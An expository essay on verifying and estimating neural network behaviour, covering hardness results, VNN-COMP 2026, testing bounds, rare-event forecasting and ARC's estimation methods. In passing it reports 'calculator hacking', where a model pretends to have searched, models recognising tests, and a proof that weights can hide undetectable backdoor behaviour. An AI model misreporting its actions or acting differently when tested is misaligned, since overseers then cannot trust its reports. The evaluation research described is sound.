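Theoretical results about transformers usually don't assume that maximum length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies transformers in which attention picks out one position instead of averaging over many, and which accept or reject texts of any length. Deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows exponentially with their size in the worst case. This too rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. For transformers with the usual softmax attention, where numbers can have any finite number of digits, the paper cites a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that no algorithm can answer verification questions in general.

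Those proofs don't apply directly to a deployed model, which has fixed limits, but they give reason to doubt that transformers as a class have a feature that makes their functions easy to determine from their weights. The EXPSPACE proof relies on transformers that encode very large counters. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* suggests looking for types of transformer that cannot encode such counters and might be easier to verify.

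### Asking questions of the weights directly

Some questions about a network's weights can always be answered with little computation. Grohe treats a network as a database of units and connections, and discusses a query language for it called FO(SUM). A query can compare weights, use the quantifiers "for every unit" and "there is a unit", and add up values over any set of units that the language can define. Grohe includes sums because ordinary first-order logic cannot express the weighted sum that a unit computes. IFP(SUM) extends the language with recursion.

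For example, a query could return the sum of the absolute values of the output unit's weights. For f, this sum is 1 + 2 = 3. The rescaling described earlier changes −2 to −0.2, which reduces the sum to 1.2 without changing the function, so the sum is an intensional property.

Weights can also reveal facts about all inputs. If ReLU units feed the output unit, and its weights and bias are all zero or positive, the network never gives a negative output. A simple query can check whether the weights and bias meet this condition. But a network can fail the check and still never give a negative output. For example, relu(2x) − relu(x) is never negative, although one of its output weights is −1.

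Evaluating an FO(SUM) query with three variables on a network of 1,000 units requires checking at most a billion combinations of units. In general, the number of combinations is a fixed power of the network's size, so evaluating the query takes polynomial time. No single FO(SUM) query can therefore decide, for every network, whether some bit input makes the network output 1, unless P = NP.

When a network has few inputs and few layers, general facts about its function can be derived from the weights. In *Query languages for neural networks*, Grohe and colleagues proved that when the numbers of inputs and hidden layers are fixed, FO(SUM) can express every question about the function that can be phrased with linear inequalities. Both conditions matter, since the satisfiability network has few layers but its number of inputs grows with the formula, and the four-unit networks have one input but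 grow deeper.

### What verifiers can handle

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method answers the question for every network, but they don't establish how hard it is for any particular network. People don't usually train networks to encode difficult logical formulas, and ordinary training may produce networks whose global properties are easier to establish.

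*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hard networks don't need finely tuned weights, because the problem stays hard when their weights are slightly disturbed. But a trained network is not just a hard network with noise added, so experiments are needed to find out how hard the problem is for trained networks.

The best recent evidence comes from a yearly contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove that a statement about a network holds for all inputs in a given region, or to find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

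| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered by each question | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of a given image | 18 of 18 |
| Networks with a special "lattice" structure | 17,000 to 67 million | Every pair of numbers between −2 and 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to a given image | 160 of 200 |
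| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Very small changes to a given image | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set bounds, described by two to six numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Logical formulas turned into networks | 100 to 35,000 | Every setting of 2 to 100 variables | 100 of 100 |

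The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a question is unless one also says which inputs the question covers. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but each question about it concerned altered versions of one image. Questions about the control systems covered the whole space in which the system operates, but those networks were tiny. The lattice networks had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled every question about them.

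In the last row, four tools settled all 100 formulas, although the formulas belong to an NP-complete family and the largest have 2^100 possible inputs. The formulas were random, and random formulas are often much easier than the worst ones of the same size. The collision-avoidance questions have also become easier in practice. When researchers first posed them, some runs took days and others did not finish. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each.

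Transformers were harder to verify. The winner settled only 123 of 200 statements about two vision transformers, which the designers had made small and simple to ease verification. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. ACT's results deserve caution, because the designers had removed the statements they could show to be false, so the test was unlikely to catch a tool that claims to prove false statements. Elsewhere in the contest, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

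Training can make a network easier to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant for this, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them. It settled about 95%, so some trained networks are much easier to verify than the worst case, at least for questions about small changes to an image.

The difficulty of answering a question about a network also depends partly on how the weights represent the function, even though the answer depends only on the function itself. A tool called ReluSplitter takes a network and a question about it, and produces another network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It changes units that would always be on, or always off, over the input region the question covers, so that they can switch.

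The contest also shows the gap between the idealised function and the machine function. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the organisers check proposed counterexamples by running the network with rounded numbers. To get repeatable verdicts, the organisers had to use a single version of the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that very close cases could still get a different verdict on another system.

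Nobody has done anything comparable for a whole large language model, which can have more than a thousand times as many weights as VGG16. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to language models such as GPT-2 one layer at a time because the verifiers could not yet handle a full model. They considered the versions of a sentence made by replacing words with synonyms. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes proofs about individual attention layers in GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million weights. Both papers prove facts only about parts of a model, and only near particular inputs.

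### Whether reading a program tells more than running it

Deriving facts from the weights is hard, but the contest gives some evidence that having them is better than having only black-box access. A tool called SobolBox searches only by running the network on chosen inputs. Of the 100 formula networks, 50 had an input that satisfied the formula, and SobolBox found one for 49 of them. It did not prove for any of the other 50 that no such input exists, while four tools that used the weights proved this for all 50.

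Without further assumptions, someone who can only run a network must try every input to rule out an exception, as with the hash program. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in a statistical setting. It gives a test of whether two sources of text have the same distribution, but the number of samples it needs grows slightly faster than the number of possible texts.

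Barak, Goldreich and colleagues settled part of the general question in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010; results first published in 2001). Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it still computes the same function but nobody can understand it. Ideally, the new text would be a "virtual black box", from which one could efficiently work out only what one could also work out by running the program. Barak and colleagues proved that this is impossible for some functions, however one writes the program.

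Their proof starts with a pair of programs. Choose two secret strings, a and b, of 256 bits each.

- Program C returns b if its input is a, and a string of zeros otherwise.
- Program D takes the text of another program as input, runs that program on a, and returns 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has the texts of both programs can give C's text to D and get 1. If C is replaced with a program Z that always returns zeros, D returns 0, unless b happens to be all zeros, which has negligible probability. One run of D therefore distinguishes C from Z. This still works after scrambling both texts, because the scrambled programs return the same outputs as the originals.

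Someone with only black-box access has no text of C to give to D. To tell C from Z, they would have to guess a, or write a program that returns b when given a, without knowing either string. The imaginary machine from earlier would almost certainly fail at both.

Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into a single program, with an extra input bit that selects which of the two to run. This is enough for Turing machines, but a network or a logical circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed size, and C's scrambled text might be too long for D. They solve this by having D supply a in encrypted form and carry out single logical steps on encrypted bits. Someone with C's text can then run C on the encrypted a, one step at a time, without seeing a itself.

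The version for circuits assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given any efficient program for one of the functions built from these, one can quickly reconstruct the full text of the original program. But someone who can only run the program cannot guess even one particular bit of information about it better than chance. If an efficient obfuscator worked for every circuit, it could be used to build one-way functions, and the result would then rule it out. So no such obfuscator exists, whether or not the assumption is true.

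If factoring large numbers is hard, the result also covers circuits made of a few layers of threshold units, which output 1 when a weighted sum reaches a certain level. ReLU units can reproduce a threshold unit, because for a whole-number sum z, relu(z + 1) − relu(z) is 1 if z is 0 or more and 0 otherwise. Some ReLU networks with few layers therefore compute functions for which any version of the weights reveals something that running the network does not. A company that holds the weights of such a network can learn more about it than customers who can only run it.

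Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it does not show that reading helps with useful programs. It does bear on a conjecture they had considered, a finite version of Rice's theorem in which any extensional property that is easy to decide from a circuit's text is also easy to decide by running the circuit. They proposed this version because the simplest one, in which no non-trivial extensional property of circuits can be decided in polynomial time, is false. One run decides whether a circuit returns 0 on an input of all zeros.

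If one-way functions exist, their functions refute a broader form of this conjecture, in which the property has to be decided only for some circuits. They did not settle the original form, which covers every circuit. It would be false if P = NP, because one could then quickly determine from a circuit's description whether some input makes it output 1, while finding this out only by running the circuit could take up to 2^n tries for n input bits.

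Weaker forms of obfuscation avoid the counterexample. An indistinguishability obfuscator only has to ensure that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. For example, adding two bits modulo 2 gives the same result as subtracting them. If a program that adds and a program that subtracts are padded to the same size and scrambled, no efficient test can tell which is which. An efficient test must give almost the same results on the scrambled versions of all programs of the same size that compute the same function, so it can't detect how the original program worked.

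If speed doesn't matter, such an obfuscator can replace each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that computes the same function. Finding that program requires checking whether two programs compute the same function, which is the coNP-complete problem again. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai described an efficient construction based on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years.

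This definition does not directly promise to hide anything about the function. Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, justify it by proving that, for efficient obfuscators, indistinguishability is equivalent to being best-possible. An obfuscator is best-possible if anything one can efficiently learn from the scrambled program, one could also efficiently learn from any other program of similar size for the same function. A scrambled version of C and D would still reveal that D accepts C, because every program for those functions reveals it.

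Obfuscation protects only against people with limited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that, if a widely held belief in complexity theory is true, no efficient indistinguishability obfuscator for formulas with three literals per clause is secure against unlimited computation. The obfuscated program's text still contains the full information, just as a satisfiability network's weights determine whether any input makes it output 1.

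Goldwasser and three co-authors proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a neural network can have behaviour that no efficient algorithm can detect by inspecting its weights.

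## What testing, bounds and proofs establish about unseen inputs

People who depend on a network usually settle for partial knowledge of its function. They measure how often it fails on a sample of inputs, prove a fact about a limited set of inputs, or estimate an average. Each method can establish something about untried inputs, but the methods differ in the assumptions and effort they require. Testing is the simplest and needs only black-box access.

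### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose a tester runs a network on a million randomly chosen inputs and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million. A network with a higher failure rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit on p is about 3 in a million at 95% confidence. After n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety, where not seeing a side effect in a trial does not show that the drug never causes it.

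A failure rate of 3 in a million would still mean 3,000 failures in a billion queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects failures this way, multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. The calculation assumes that queries are independent and conditions stay fixed. The total also depends on whether "failure" covers only harmful answers or also gibberish.

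Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take 3 billion trials without a failure. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli concluded for similar reasons, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of software on which lives depend.

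The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. KataGo's record in ordinary games put no limit on how often it would lose to an opponent who deliberately built rings of stones.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to make tests at OpenAI resemble real use. They took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the rates in real use. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

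OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of how often a model would show a given behavior. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what people asked. On average, their GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

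Replaying real conversations also reduces the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Prompted to distinguish tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9% of runs from each traditional evaluation, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

However, simulation is still a form of sampling, so it can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations.

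### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A test with no failures doesn't show how close the network came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful reply, even if it has not yet produced one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities for the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a large deployment will be.

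Suppose one in 100 tested prompts has a probability of at least 10^−6 of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. One prompt in 100,000 would then have a probability of at least 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60. A tester could make this forecast from a thousand prompts without seeing a harmful reply.

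Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes a single forward pass per prompt. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving misuse. They tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, always drawing test and deployment prompts from the same source.

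Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that these forecasts assume that the trend continues beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that carry the highest risk. They tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

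A better forecasting formula can't solve this if the network's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. The hash program from earlier is an extreme example, because it returns 0 on every input anyone is likely to test, whether or not some password makes it return 1.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore kept the formula and trained the networks further, so that forecasts from small samples would match the results on much larger ones. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two experiments, one with a language model guarding a password and the other with an agent avoiding traps on a grid. But the training can correct the forecast for a rare kind of input only if the larger samples include such inputs.

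### Sampling with help from the weights

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one reply per prompt. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they first took the reply produced by choosing the highest-scoring token at each step, then sampled 10,000 replies.

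| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Someone who has the model's weights can estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples by using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues add a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values, which makes harmful replies more likely, and sample replies from this altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

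For example, suppose the original model gives harmful replies with probability 1 in 10,000 and the altered model with probability 1 in 10. In 500 samples, the original would probably give none and the altered model about 50. If each of those 50 replies is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate of the original's probability of a harmful reply is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

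The estimate for one prompt can also reveal little about similar prompts. Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful reply to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Another AI model reworded the request in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. For the riskiest version, the estimate was 19%.

Importance sampling can give an unstable estimate if the altered model rarely gives some of the harmful replies that the original would give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that such replies get enormous weights when they do appear. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the unaltered model's internal values to judge which unfinished replies are heading towards the rare event, and devote more of their samples to continuing those.

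Another method builds new internal states by recombining parts of observed ones as if the parts were independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

### What follows from the architecture alone

Some facts about a network's behavior on all inputs follow from its architecture, whatever its weights. In most language models, a rule called the causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. The first layer's values at position 10 therefore depend only on the first ten tokens. The second layer computes its values at position 10 from first-layer values at positions 1 to 10, so these also depend only on the first ten tokens, as do the values at position 10 in every later layer. So changing token 11 cannot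 change the model's scores at position 10.

This short argument covers all 10^5000 inputs of 1,000 tokens without a forward pass. It is exact for the idealised function, but on a real server a longer text can change the order of addition and therefore the last digits of the result. The argument also holds for a network with random weights, so we can't use it to find out anything the network learned.

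Other theorems show that a given architecture cannot compute certain functions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe Minsky and Papert's work as an early attempt to classify what networks can and cannot compute. Their result about exclusive-or concerned a single unit, but similar limits apply to networks with one hidden layer. Consider the function that gives the smaller of two numbers, or 0 if the smaller one is negative. Two hidden layers are enough to compute it:

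m(x1, x2) = relu(relu(x2) − relu(−x2) − relu(x2 − x1))

The first two terms inside the outer brackets add up to x2, and subtracting the third leaves the smaller of the two numbers.

No ReLU network with one hidden layer and no ReLU on its output computes m for all pairs of real numbers, however many units it has. Each hidden unit bends the output by the same amount all along a straight line, so if the output bends anywhere on a line, it bends along the whole line, except perhaps where lines cross. But m bends along the line x1 = x2 only where both numbers are positive.

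On the four pairs of bits, however, m is the "and" function, which a single hidden unit can compute. With enough units, one hidden layer can also approximate m to any desired accuracy on any bounded region. The theorem rules out an exact match on all real numbers, which few users would need.

Limits on size can matter more in practice. In a network with one input and a single hidden layer, each hidden unit adds at most one bend. The chain of 40 copies of t uses 80 units, but reproducing its zigzag in a single layer would take about 1.1 trillion.

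Language models are also limited in what they can compute in one forward pass, because the number of steps grows only about as fast as the square of the length of the text. Working out who wins from a given chess position on an n-by-n board provably takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. So no transformer with a fixed size and number format can correctly determine the winner in one forward pass for boards of every size. This argument doesn't apply to the ordinary 8-by-8 board, because it requires n to grow without limit.

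### Different prompts, different internal states

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (October 2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, a transformer language model gives different internal states to different prompts. The internal state here is the list of numbers at the last position, from which the model computes its scores for the next token. The proof uses the architecture and a few facts about training, but not the values of the weights.

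The small network f shows why collisions are so unlikely. It gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden values only because its weights on x1 and x2 are exactly equal. Two weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being equal.

In the general proof, Nikolaou and colleagues consider how the distance between the states of two given prompts varies with the weights. Because every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by describing weights that give the two prompts different states. They then show that a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot squeeze a region of weights with volume into a set without any. The probability that the two prompts share a state therefore stays at zero after any fixed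 number of steps. Since there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

The theorem assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, that the vocabulary and prompt length are finite, and that the training step sizes are between 0 and 1. It also requires a smooth non-linear function, which excludes ReLU. With ReLU, if the two hidden units of a network like f have only negative weights and biases, all four pairs of bits give the hidden values (0, 0). If each of these six numbers is equally likely to be negative or positive, this happens with probability 1 in 64. Even with a smooth function, someone can deliberately create a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same starting values.

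Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. The smallest distances between states were far above 10^−6, the threshold for counting two states as the same.

Rounding still makes collisions unavoidable in some real models. A state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2^65,536 possible values, or about 10^19,728. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^20,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a state. The theorem applies to the idealised function, and the comparisons show only that collisions in the machine function are rare among the prompts tried.

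Two prompts can produce different internal states and still get the same reply. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from internal states to next-token probabilities, but these can differ slightly between two prompts while the most likely token stays the same. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between states, so they could differ only in the hundredth decimal place.

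One practical use is to recover a prompt from a record of the model's internal states. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, starts at the first position and tries tokens until one reproduces the recorded state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. For a 1,000-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it tries at most 100 million candidates, whereas there are 10^5000 possible whole prompts. Because SIPIT needs recorded states from a run, it can't help someone find out whether any input would make the model print a password if they have no record of such a run.

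### Bounds that cover every input in a region

To rule out an output over a whole region, one can compute with ranges instead of single numbers. This is called interval arithmetic. Take the small exclusive-or network

f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + x2) − 2 relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

on the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum s = x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], so the first hidden unit lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1]. Doubling the second range and subtracting it from the first gives [−2, 2] for the output.

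The true range is [0, 1]. The interval calculation is correct but loose, because it forgets that both units depend on the same sum. An output of −2 would need the first unit to be 0 and the second to be 1, which would require s to be 0 and 2 at once. Splitting the square where s = 1 and keeping the formula on each side removes the problem:

| Quantity | Whole square | Where s ≤ 1 | Where s ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
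| First hidden unit | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [1, 2] |
| Second hidden unit | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] |
| Output from the ranges alone | [−2, 2] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| Output from the linear formula | None, as f bends at s = 1 | s, so [0, 1] | 2 − s, so [0, 1] |

On the right-hand side, splitting alone still gives [−1, 2]. Calculating the range from the simplified formula, 2 − s, gives the exact answer.

Each split decides whether one ReLU unit is on or off, and in some networks with n hidden units all 2^n combinations can occur. This happens, for example, when a network has n inputs between 0 and 1 and its i-th hidden unit computes relu(xi − 0.5), because each unit depends on a different input. With fewer inputs, fewer combinations can occur. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 units needs at most 45,151 cases, because 300 lines divide a plane into at most that many regions.

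A verifier may not need to check all 2^n combinations, even when all of them occur. If the network just adds up the n units relu(xi − 0.5), interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, n/2], without any splitting. Interval arithmetic treats the units as independent, and this keeps the range exact because they share no inputs. Verifiers avoid unnecessary checks by splitting only where a bound is too loose.

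Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Its bounds hold for every input in the region, regardless of how inputs are distributed. If the calculation allows for rounding at each step, the bounds also hold for the machine function. But in deep networks they can become too loose to be useful.

The zigzag chain is a good example. On inputs between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] after one copy of

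t(x) = relu(2x) − relu(4x − 2)

It gives [−6, 4] after two and [−14, 8] after three. After 40 copies, the range runs from about −2.2 trillion to 1.1 trillion.

The true range is still [0, 1], and proving this takes only two cases. If x is between 0 and 0.5, t(x) is 2x, and if x is between 0.5 and 1, t(x) is 2 − 2x. In both cases the output is between 0 and 1, so the same argument applies to the next copy. Someone who notices that the network repeats one step can prove an exact bound for all 40 copies without examining any of the 1.1 trillion straight pieces.

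### Proofs built on an account of the mechanism

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) applied this idea to small trained transformers. Each had one layer of attention and had learned to output the largest number in a list. The researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all possible lists, using an account of how the network works to shorten the proof.

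For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, the simplest proof is to run the network on all 64^4 lists (about 16.8 million), which gives the exact accuracy. If researchers believe that attention favours larger numbers and that the network then copies the number with the most attention, they could instead check how strongly attention favours the larger number in each of the 64 × 64 pairs, and how reliably the network copies each number. Combining the worst results from these few thousand checks would give a bound that covers every list. But the bound might be well below the true accuracy, because the worst attention and the worst copying may never occur on the same list. Interval arithmetic gave −2 for the same reason.

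*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed bound on performance. The explanation may come from any source, because a wrong one makes the bound weak but not false. A good explanation allows a shorter proof of a tighter bound, so the proof also tests the explanation. The paper names two later papers, from 2024 and 2025, that use the method.

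*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross and colleagues, reports preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. But the researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what the network writes after attention has chosen a position, and the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". Trained weights never match a neat explanation exactly, and a proof has to assume that all the small deviations combine in the worst way.

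For example, suppose 1,000 leftover terms are each either 0.01 or −0.01. A proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a total of magnitude 10. If the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the magnitude would typically be about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might accept estimates of the typical case in place of worst-case guarantees.

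### Estimating averages from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has taken up this approach. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the group set out to predict network outputs better than random sampling does. Its "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture that, for anything one can estimate by running a network on random inputs, there is a method that uses the network's structure and does at least as well.

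For the small network f, such a method is easy to find. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum is then normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 2. A standard formula for the average of ReLU over a normal distribution gives 0.5642 for the first hidden unit and 0.1996 for the second. The average output is therefore 0.5642 − 2 × 0.1996, or about 0.165. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 1,700 forward passes.

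The next layer of a deeper network is harder, because its inputs are outputs of ReLU and no longer follow a bell curve. But each unit in a wide network takes a weighted sum of hundreds of these values, and if the weights are random, that sum again comes close to following a bell curve. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) keeps track of the remaining differences from a bell curve. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are feedforward networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

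The method describes the values in each layer by numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones describe how the values vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Starting from the known distribution of inputs, the method uses the weights to calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking more orders takes more computation but gives a smaller error.

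Wu and colleagues proved that, in a network with n units per layer, the best version of their method needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach an error of about ε, provided ε is small enough. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. For eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

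These comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC did not optimise the code for the hardware.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last hidden layer so that each unit gave 1 if its total was above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes a unit's average output the probability that its total is above 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes, the method estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with a typical error below 30%. A sample of 5,695 inputs would almost always contain no such events, and finding none only limits the probability to about 1 in 1,900.

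An estimate is weaker than a proof, though. The theorem bounds the error on average over random choices of the weights, so the error for any one network could be larger. The estimate also depends on a stated distribution of inputs. Even an exact average would not show that an event never happens, unless that average is zero.

The method's greatest limitation is its reliance on random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that training can make specific higher-order departures from the bell curve much more important, and that an estimator would need "advice" about which ones to track. ARC plans to update this advice at each training step. Its eventual goal, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically without ever having seen it do so.

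Wu and colleagues call the underlying conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. This is consistent with the 2022 proof that weights can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection detects, because the conjecture assumes the estimator has a record of how training or an adversary chose the weights. People who download a model normally receive only the weights, without this record.

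## The dispute over whether trained networks are already understood

People need verifiers, forecasts and estimators largely because having a network's weights doesn't tell them what it does on every input. Yet Guest and colleagues call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to claim that we do not know how neural networks work. Whether their view conflicts with the need for such tools depends on what they say people know.

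### What Guest and colleagues say people know

They object to applying mysterianism, the view that people cannot understand the human mind, to machines that people built. They argue that we know the structure of a network's mechanism because we designed it, and that we also know what the network is for and which function we asked it to approximate.

Guest and colleagues list the mechanism, which is the forward pass; what a network is for, which is the job it does for its users, such as sorting photographs; and the function we asked it to approximate, which is the target function. They do not list the function the network computes, which includes its errors.

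They can reject mysterianism without knowing the computed function. Nobody can say whether the hash program from earlier ever returns 1, but how it works is not mysterious. They would need to know the function to show that experts have no important questions left to answer about networks. They do say that experts grasp the "computational properties" of these systems. Some of those properties follow from the forward pass, such as the number of steps and the fact that every run ends. Whether any prompt makes a language model print a certain password is a property of the computed function, and experts generally can't answer questions like that.

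They say that we know the mechanism because people designed and built it, but this reason fits the architecture better than the weights. Engineers chose the number of layers and the type of attention, while training set the weights. The engineers have the weights saved in a file, so the claim that we know the mechanism still holds. But a designer can usually explain why each part is there. In the small network f, the second hidden unit has a bias of −1 so that, when the inputs are bits, it stays at zero unless both are 1. Nobody can give a reason like this for most of the weights in a language model.

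Guest and colleagues also try to explain why people make what they see as a mistaken claim, that nobody understands networks. They argue that "understanding" is not a technical term in these discussions, and that people use it to sell AI by making it seem mysterious. This may well explain why some people make the claim, but it can't show that they are wrong, because a seller's motives don't affect whether anyone can answer a given question about a network.

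### Pendulums and databases

Networks often surprise the people who made them. Guest and colleagues have a good reply to the many people who take this as evidence that nobody understands networks. They say that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways we can't predict or control, and that experts understand them anyway.

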